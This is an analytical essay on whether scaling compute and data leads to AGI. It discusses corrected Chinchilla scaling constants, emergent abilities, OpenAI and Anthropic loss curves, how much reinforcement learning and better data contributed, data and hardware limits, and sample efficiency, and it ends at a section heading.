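The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colors of the dots in a chart from the original paper, then fitted the formula again. They had noticed that the published margins of error were implausibly narrow, since margins that small would have required about 600,000 training runs and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. They had also rounded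 β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone made the fit noticeably worse.

| | Published fit (2022) | Corrected fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 49 times |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
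| Predicted loss with 91 times Chinchilla's compute | 1.81 | 1.89 |

On the corrected fit, halving the reducible loss takes only about 49 times the compute, but the irreducible loss is also higher, so there is less left to remove. Chinchilla's reducible loss was about 0.16 on the corrected fit and 0.25 on the published one. For a model with 91 times Chinchilla's compute, the corrected fit predicts a higher loss than the published fit does. The correction also removed an inconsistency, because the published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla had 20, as the team's other two methods recommended.

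Nobody has derived these scaling laws from first principles for the networks developers use. The blog post *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) suggests that the laws come from the data. Very simple (linear) networks provably first learn the patterns that account for most of the variation in their data, then patterns that account for less and less. The post conjectures that ordinary networks learn in almost the same way. Artificial datasets with a different structure produce quite different curves. If the conjecture is right, the slope of the curve could change when developers run out of one kind of text and switch to another.

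The formula is also an approximation. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another, and on one large set of runs its errors in predicting models larger than those in the fit were about a third as big as the first formula's. For the most distant predictions, the two were about equally accurate. Genewein and colleagues note that simple scaling laws sometimes break down.

Small models that beat bigger ones are weaker evidence against premise 1 than they seem. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, the researcher Sara Hooker has found that compact models on a public leaderboard consistently outperform larger predecessors. But premise 1 is about compute, and a small model may have used a lot of it by training on a great deal of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss out of a fixed training budget. Developers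 often use far more tokens because a small model is cheaper to run.

Premise 1 is therefore in good shape for pretraining loss, on similar data, at sizes not too far beyond those already tested.

### Why predicting text might require understanding

Premise 2 needs a reason to think that a better predictor of text is also better at other things. Gwern's essay offers one by following a model through its training, with loss measured in bits per character. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers the loss to about 5, learning words lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together lowers it to just under 3. The model's sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, and people score about 0.7.

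The errors that remain as a language model's loss falls include predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer, or treating a dead character as alive. To avoid them, a model has to keep track of what the text is about. These errors are rare, so correcting them barely reduces the average loss. Gwern estimates that using "he" and "she" perfectly, rather than guessing at random, would lower the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. On this view, the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable, because they require most of what people call intelligence.

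Memorization can't replace this kind of learning indefinitely. A general procedure for addition takes as much space in a network as thousands of memorized sums, so early in training the network may do better by memorizing. But the internet contains far too many sums to store, and at some point learning the procedure takes less space than memorizing. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the point more generally: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" (quoted in Rushing and Gomez-Lavin).

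There is some evidence that the gains are broad. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training data. Loss was higher on these texts than on text similar to the training data, but the gap stayed roughly constant as both losses fell.

The argument applies much better to a perfect predictor than to any model that people will build. Gwern admits that it feels "too much like a magic trick". A model might need more text than exists before subtle things like logic affected its loss enough for it to learn them. It might also keep lowering its loss by absorbing more facts, without reasoning any better. Chinchilla's loss was only about 9% to 15% above the floor, depending on the fit, yet it got almost a third of the MMLU questions wrong. That fits Gwern's view that the last reductions in loss matter most, but it also means that the total loss is a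 poor guide to which abilities a model has.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They collected tasks on which small models do no better than chance but large ones suddenly score above it. GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit sums right as compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The paper's appendix lists 137 emergent abilities, according to *Emergence* (2025).

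The Word in Context test asks a model to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the cause was the network's design or the practice of training it to predict the next token, and they suggested trying a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute, so the explanation that something essential was missing was plausible but wrong.

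In a contrasting example, training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer perform worse and helped only much larger ones. But another team soon got the same ability from smaller models with a different design, so an ability that first appears at a certain size may not need that size. Wei and colleagues stress that better data can also lower the size required.

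In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the sudden jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 3% to 33% to 77%, so steady improvement on individual digits looks like a breakthrough. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted how many changes would turn the model's answer into the correct one, the jumps in arithmetic disappeared. They could also create apparent jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough measure.

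Wei and colleagues had already found part of this effect. On six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose accuracy stayed close to chance. But they doubted that this explained all the jumps, since some occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and cannot be partly right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that any measure that turns a gradually changing score into pass or fail can still produce a jump in such cases, as can a test that mixes easy and hard questions.

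Some sudden changes do seem to be real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several measures, including word length and vocabulary. These measures are continuous, so a pass mark could not have caused the jumps. Because the models were small, this is evidence that networks can reorganize abruptly, but not that large scale causes this.

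Both sides agree that larger models do better on these tasks, but they disagree about whether the improvement was predictable. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, an ability that looks absent may already be growing, and a finer measure could show how fast. If some abilities really do appear without warning, a model's failure today is poor evidence that a larger one will fail, but a smooth loss curve is no reason to be confident that it will succeed. A defender of scale can't rely on predictability to support a forecast of AGI and also on unpredictability to explain away the abilities that are still missing.

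### Is a trend in loss a trend in ability?

Gary Marcus objected in March 2022 that the measures that had improved with scale did not capture "genuine comprehension", as he recalled in Fortune three years later. Narayanan and Kapoor developed a similar objection in more detail in June 2024, arguing that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, while users care about what it can do. No law predicts which abilities will appear next, or whether new ones will keep appearing. If models can only learn tasks represented in their training data, more data will stop helping once it adds no new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor leaned toward that view, and saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They thought there might be a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none.

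Gwern's own essay shows how loosely loss is connected to ability. Gwern credits GPT-3 with halving GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and asks what another 30% reduction would bring. But the 3.3 uses base-2 logarithms, while the 1.73 comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural-log units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by only about a quarter. Whether the reduction was a half or a quarter, nobody could have calculated from it that GPT-3 would learn new tasks from examples in its prompt, and Gwern didn't know of anyone who had predicted this quantitatively.

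Defenders of scale can reply that abilities follow trends too. Genewein and colleagues write that, over a limited range, scaling laws have predicted very well how capabilities improve with compute. But scores on a single test typically rise quickly and then level off as models approach the maximum. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach that point within two years of release, and that test questions have leaked into training data. A newer method combines many benchmarks into a common scale, so that a trend can continue after any one test becomes too easy. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because it can forecast a model's general level, though it doesn't forecast whether a particular missing ability will appear.

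Results since 2024 are evidence against the idea that models can't go far beyond their training data. Genewein and colleagues list several achievements of 2026, including a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The finished proof can't have been in the training data. So Narayanan and Kapoor were too pessimistic about how much further models would get. But current models also train with reinforcement learning and reason at length before answering. Their success therefore doesn't show that lower pretraining loss produced these abilities, so it doesn't refute the claim about scaling alone.

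Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the larger problem is that premise 2 is untestable as people usually state it. The claim about loss is falsifiable because the loss could stop falling. But people who claim that new abilities will emerge don't specify which ones or when, so no failure can count against that claim. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the claim about loss the weak scaling hypothesis, which is different from Gwern's weak hypothesis about finding the right algorithms.

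Defenders of scale could fix this by predicting how much compute a model will need to gain a specific ability. Word in Context would have been a good test if someone had predicted the result before Google trained PaLM. Long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, would be a good test now. Defenders could predict how much more compute it will take to raise that score with the same basic design.

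## How much recent progress came from scale, and how far scale can go

By early 2025, many people thought that more pretraining no longer brought much improvement. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end", because there is only one internet to train on. Two months later, Marcus argued in Fortune that adding data and compute no longer brought the gains it once had. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to longer reasoning instead. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that the years since 2020 had been an age of scaling and that AI was now returning to an "age of research".

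If they were right, either loss had stopped falling as compute grew, which would refute premise 1, or developers could no longer get the resources to keep scaling, which would refute premise 3.

### Did pretraining stall?

Outsiders could only guess at OpenAI's loss figures until November 22, 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Each model was measured after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning, on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of data. The values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token.

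| | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The skeptics were partly right. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

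The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5, as the scaling law predicts. The law only predicts what happens when a developer uses more compute. If OpenAI spent most of those years without a much bigger pretraining run, its flat curve reflects that and is little evidence about the law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the new figures as confirmation that pretraining had become boring without hitting a limit.

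These figures support Premise 2 less. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is specific enough to test, but "transformative" could mean almost anything. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

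The earlier period looks more like one drop followed by a long flat stretch than the steady decline the slower line might suggest. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by about 0.07 between late 2022 and early 2026, but the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered it by 0.08.

One explanation for the change is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, says it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements, and then used compute it previously couldn't. gw considers this the leading explanation and faults METR for leaving it out. If gw is right, the recent rate is a poor guide to the future. Averaged over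 the roughly three and a half years since GPT-4, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is only about 0.04 a year.

The measurement could also be flawed. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that the held-out dataset is small. OpenAI also switched tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the switch could have hidden real progress in 2024, though it wouldn't explain the drop in 2026.

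Ord also worries that newer models train on more code, which would give them an advantage on a test made of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. Across 19 models whose parameters anyone can download, losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated after correcting for differences between tokenizers. But the sample included none of OpenAI's 13 models.

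If the drop is real, it could come from more compute or from better methods and data, some of them found with AI's help. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would largely settle the question. The models of 2026 should lie further along the same curve as their predecessors if compute explains the drop, and below that curve if better methods or data do, because their loss would be lower than the old methods would reach with the same compute.

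People outside OpenAI can't infer the missing compute figures from the loss, because they don't know the loss floor for this dataset. The following illustration assumes that reducible loss, the part above the floor, falls with compute on OpenAI's code at the rate in the corrected Chinchilla fit. If the floor is 0.3, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes a quarter of the reducible loss and takes about 5 times the compute. If the floor is 0.6, the same drop removes almost half and takes about 40 times the compute.

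On December 4, Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to Pachocki. (Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was also the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper.) According to Techkoll, METR's first reading was that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different datasets, so their values can't be compared directly. Still, the continued fall in Anthropic's loss is evidence against the idea that pretraining had stalled everywhere, and it fits gw's suggestion that much of the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve was specific to OpenAI.

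METR found no matching break in two broad measures of ability: its own capability index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. In a December 5 research note, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers. Improving this ability would raise benchmark scores without changing loss. Techkoll stresses that this is a hypothesis and that the note was lightly reviewed.

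### What reinforcement learning added

The clearest example of progress without lower loss is the step from GPT-4o to o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's capability index, and attributes much of the gain to RL. The best score on that index has been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so the 22-point gain would be about 16 months of progress. Some of the gain presumably came from inference compute, since o3 reasons at length before it answers, but RL taught the model to use that reasoning well.

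Kaplan makes the same point about Anthropic's models. Large-scale RL greatly improved their abilities but barely changed their loss, so much of what makes a model capable doesn't show up in its loss.

Ivanov tried to measure how common this is, using 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 that ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. With loss held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress (52%, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%) therefore came without a reduction in loss.

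Better data and better designs also lower loss and account for part of the other half, so scale probably contributed well under half of these models' progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models.

These findings refute the idea that bigger pretraining runs alone produced the models of 2026. They are compatible with the broader claim that progress came from scale, because developers also scaled up the compute used for RL and long reasoning. But researchers had to make RL work on language models before anyone could scale it. Anyone who said in 2022 that scaling the methods of the day would be enough was predicting something different from what happened.

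It isn't clear how long RL can keep adding so much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier use of RL arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar change in three of four measures. The fourth, which showed no acceleration, was based on WeirdML, a coding test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. If so, the gains from RL are narrower than those in the headline index.

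In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. Each company sped up once, whereas one might expect the leading edge to have sped up twice if AI progress were speeding up further AI progress. The writer suspects that each speedup came when that company scaled up RL.

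Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while growth in its training compute did not speed up, so a bigger training budget is not a good explanation for the speedup. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI's help with research. Davidson and METR disagree about the cause, but neither relies on faster growth in total compute. A company can still spend a larger share of its compute on RL.

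Any speedup from shifting compute to RL would be temporary. A company that starts with very little RL can increase it much faster than its total compute until RL takes up a large part of the budget. After that, RL can grow only as fast as total compute. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued, when Grok 4 and GPT-5 were new, that RL had almost caught up with pretraining. If the acceleration then stopped, it would have brought the longer-term trend forward by less than a year.

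### How much came from better data

Developers can also lower loss or raise ability without using more compute. The best public attempt to separate the sources of such gains in pretraining is *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models with different combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

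They couldn't compare the models by loss because the training data differed. Instead, they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and estimated how many times more compute older data or models would need to reach the same score. This multiple is the compute efficiency gain. Over the six years, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so new data helped old models about as much as new ones.

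Better data is not counted as part of scale here. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, consists of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, is far larger and was filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter uses only about 6 billion tokens, so even the old collection was big enough, and such a run gains only from the new collection's choice of pages, not its size. Filtering also reduces the amount of text. If scale included any improvement in data, hardly any evidence could count against the claim that progress came from scale.

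The two gains multiply to about 44 times. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, which would be about 4,100 times over the same six years. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, compute would account for about two-thirds of the combined growth, better data for a fifth, and better models for about a tenth. This is a rough calculation for pretraining, but it agrees with an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the gains in language modeling to growing compute.

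The experiment's main weakness is its small size, since training Chinchilla took almost 60,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to take in mediocre text and filter it during training. Strictly filtering the data beforehand can even hurt large models, because a developer who runs out of good pages has to repeat the same ones dozens of times.

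They also think their figure of 3.7 understates the value of better models. Much research on model design aims to make larger runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting bigger networks into the available memory, and the value of that work barely shows up in small experiments.

### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations in small models, they could explain a factor of less than 10, and other published results suggested less than another factor of 10, leaving most of the gain unexplained.

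Researchers found much of the gain in training efficiency by comparing two designs over a range of sizes. The transformer, which underlies today's language models, improves faster with compute than the older LSTM it replaced, so its advantage grows with the size of the training run. By extrapolating to large runs, the researchers could account for a gain of about 6,930 times, most of it from the switch to transformers. Algorithmic progress for small models has been much slower than the usual figures suggest.

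If a method's benefit depends on scale, there is no single correct figure for how much progress came from scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for "mixture of experts", a design that runs only a few parts of a large network for each token. Suppose the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who adopts it and also moves from the smaller run to the larger one increases effective compute by a factor of 400,000. That gain can be divided in two equally correct ways. If the design is counted first, it contributes a factor of 1.1 and scale contributes about 364,000. If scale is counted first, it contributes 100,000 and the design contributes 4.

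Companies could publish better evidence by running a test Davidson suggests. They would train a model with this year's methods and last year's compute, then work out how much compute last year's methods would need to match it. In the invented example, this gives a 2.5-fold gain, while the usual comparison between the newest models gives about a 3-fold gain. Publishing such results for OpenAI's 2026 models would show how much of the drop in loss came from methods alone.

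Outsiders usually have to rely on a company's own account of what caused its progress. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it can confidently attribute the gains it has identified to human research, but keeps the details secret. The article gives a larger training run as another likely cause.

These studies partly support the scale claim. More compute was probably the largest single source of progress in pretraining up to 2025, and several of the best ideas were valuable because they let developers use more compute. Since then, a large part of the improvement has come from RL and from methods that no scaling law predicted.

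### How much text is left

Premise 3 requires developers to keep getting more data as well as more compute. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training datasets kept growing as they had been, developers would run out of this text between 2026 and 2032.

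The corrected Chinchilla formula suggests that much of the possible gain from scaling would come before the stock of training data runs out. The table shows the formula's results for a training run that uses the whole stock once.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 0.16 |
| All public text, 20 tokens per parameter | 15 trillion | 300 trillion | 3 × 10²⁸ | 0.02 |
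| All public text, 2,000 tokens per parameter | 150 billion | 300 trillion | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.07 |

With the ratio that is best for training, the text would last until a run used about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute, which would eliminate about 85% of Chinchilla's reducible loss. According to Patel and Han, however, the leading models use up to 100 times as many tokens as that ratio implies. At 100 times, the text would run out with a hundredth as much compute, and more than twice as much reducible loss would remain as with the best ratio. These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the training runs used to fit it, so they are only rough estimates of the limit.

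A developer who hits the limit can still make the model larger, repeat text or use other data, such as private documents, images and video. The most important option may be synthetic data, which AI generates. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024) that when each generation of a model learned mainly from the previous generation's output, rare things gradually disappeared from what it produced. But Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that performance stayed stable if they kept the original human data and added the synthetic data to it.

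Neither experiment shows that synthetic text can substitute for hundreds of trillions of new human tokens. Synthetic text is most promising where a program can check the output, such as code that has to pass tests, because the check adds information the model didn't have. Most essays and conversations can't be checked this way. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, although they know companies use it widely. If it doesn't help much, they expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall, because there is a limit to how much anyone can improve a fixed set of pages.

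The limit on text also matters less if progress comes from training after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. In that case, developers might never need the remaining text. However, they say it is unclear to what extent further training depends on better pretraining.

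### Chips, power and money

Larger training runs need more chips and more electricity to power them. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times their estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Power was the tightest limit. Chip production, limited by the capacity to package chips and make fast memory, would allow about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The supply of data and the time needed to move information between chips were looser limits.

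On the corrected Chinchilla fit, 10,000 times the compute would cut the reducible loss to about a fifth. Scaling could still go much further physically, but only if developers built on an unprecedented scale. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that training compute would keep growing until 2026, when the first one-gigawatt sites for a single AI company were due. One, in Abilene, Texas, is being developed for OpenAI by Oracle and the builder Crusoe. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Each further step at the recent pace needs several times more computing power, and better chips provide only part of that increase.

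Sevilla and colleagues asked how much scaling would be possible, but left open whether companies would pay for it. At the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues estimate, halving the reducible loss on the corrected fit would take a little under three years if spending kept growing, but almost ten if spending stopped growing and only cheaper hardware helped.

Keeping up the recent pace means multiplying spending by 2.5 every year. A company that spends $1 billion on training hardware would need to spend about $39 billion four years later. Investors will presumably pay only as long as each new model earns enough. Pretraining also has to compete for chips with RL, research experiments and paying customers. So growth in compute could stop for lack of money well before it reaches physical limits.

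### Do hardware limits rule out AGI?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for making large models cheaper to run, thinks the physical limits to scaling are close. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) starts from the fact that computing is a physical process. A chip has to move information from memory to where it calculates, and as calculation becomes more efficient, moving the information takes up a larger share of the resources used. Dettmers argues that the transformer is already close to the best design under this constraint.

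Developers train AI models on graphics processors (GPUs). According to Dettmers, the older ways of improving these chips' performance for the money stopped working around 2018, and later gains came from features that can be added only once, such as circuits for multiplying tables of numbers and the use of fewer digits in calculations. Steady progress in AI needs exponentially growing resources, which soon become unaffordable without better chips. Dettmers expected perhaps one or two more years of useful scaling.

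Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu accepts that physical limits exist but argues that developers are far from reaching them. Recent large training runs used only about a fifth of their chips' theoretical capacity, and some older runs used a much larger share. Models also lag behind hardware. Developers had trained the models available in late 2025 on older chips, and much larger clusters of newer chips were only beginning to come into use.

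Fu is persuasive about the near future. OpenAI's loss fell faster in the following year than at any time since GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining was almost exhausted. But this doesn't refute Dettmers, because the one or two years Dettmers gave are not over and some of the drop may have come from better methods. Fu's reserves are also finite. A developer can double the use of existing chips only a couple of times, and each doubling lowers the reducible loss by about 12%, the same as doubling compute.

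Dettmers's conclusion also depends on a demanding definition of AGI that includes physical work. Data for robots is expensive to collect, so limited resources are a more serious problem for physical work than for purely cognitive work. Even if compute stops growing soon, AGI is out of reach only if it needs more compute than developers will have by then, and neither Dettmers nor Fu shows how much it needs.

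## Whether models that learn slowly and stop learning can be general

If premise 4 is false, AGI requires something this kind of training can't supply, even with unlimited compute. One candidate is people's ability to learn a new skill from little experience and keep it. A language model needs an enormous amount of data and stays mostly fixed once its developer releases it. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists data efficiency and continual learning (lasting learning from experience after deployment, without losing earlier skills) among six problems on which language models have supposedly made no progress.

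Slow learning and stopping learning are separate objections, because a learner could have either problem without the other. Current models learn slowly in training and often quickly within a session, but they don't retain what they learned once the session ends.

### How much more text a model needs

*AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay by a parent of two small children, gives a deliberately high estimate of what a child hears by the age of four. It assumes 100 words a minute, 12 hours a day:

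100 × 60 × 12 × 365 × 4 ≈ 105 million words

The true number is probably 10 to 100 times lower. In June 2026, Patel extended the count to adulthood in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel calls close to a million-fold difference.

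That figure is at the top of the range. If a word counts as one token, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has read 50,000 times as much as the adult, and one trained on 100 trillion has read 500,000 times as much. To read a million times as much, a model would have to train on 200 trillion tokens, or two-thirds of what Villalobos and colleagues estimated to be all usable public text.

The ratio also compares how much experience models and people get without accounting for how much they learn. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, but a leading model ends up knowing far more law, chemistry and foreign languages than any adult. It is better to compare them on a single skill, such as driving. Teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data as a teenager,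 even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience with moving objects.

### Whether evolution counts as training

A common defense of the models is that people don't start from nothing. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on LessWrong, argues that most of the gap between people and models disappears in a fair comparison. It cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize objects such as ladders and monsters. The time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to more than 20 when the main visual cues were masked, and many players resorted to memorizing moves. Much of a person's speed at a new game therefore comes from knowledge they already had, through evolution or childhood.

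Patel doubts that evolution did for the human brain what pretraining does for a model. The human genome is about 3 gigabytes by Patel's count, and only 1% to 2% of it codes for proteins, whereas the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. The genome is therefore too small to hold a trained network. Patel suggests that evolution instead found good settings for the learning process and good measures of error for the brain to reduce.

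A small genome could still give a child an enormous head start, since a short program can describe a very good learner. But if evolution found a learning method that makes 200 million words enough, that doesn't help the case for scale, because developers lack that method and can't get it by buying more chips.

Patel estimates that also counting the sights, sounds and touch of childhood would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap to roughly a thousandfold. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that this nonverbal data may match or exceed the training data of a leading model. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, yet people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else. He adds that a fair count would include the images in a model's training data.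 These objections make it unlikely that the sheer volume of sensory data explains human efficiency.

### Whether a bigger model would learn faster

Larger models learn more from each token. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, with the about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, models may learn inefficiently because they are still too small.

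The Chinchilla formula shows how much size could help. When a developer splits compute in the best way, the size term is β/α times the data term, so the reducible loss is (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no size term. It would reach the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, D′:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, so D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The published constants give a saving of 8.5 times and the corrected ones 7.1 times, close to Patel's figure of about 10. But Patel assumes a model trained at the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and leading models use up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter. At 100 times, the size term is about five times the data term, and the saving rises to roughly 150 times. That concedes much more to scale than Patel does, but it would still leave a factor of more than 300 unexplained at 10 trillion tokens, assuming the formula holds so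 far beyond the runs used to fit it.

Byrnes proposes comparing people with learning algorithms that have had equivalent data. Any known general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds with videos and books, then 30 hours of driving practice. Byrnes says no existing algorithm would then drive like a person. The post's author agrees that a few ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run this experiment, and two years of driving is still hundreds of times more than a teenager needs.

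### Why training on something new erases something old

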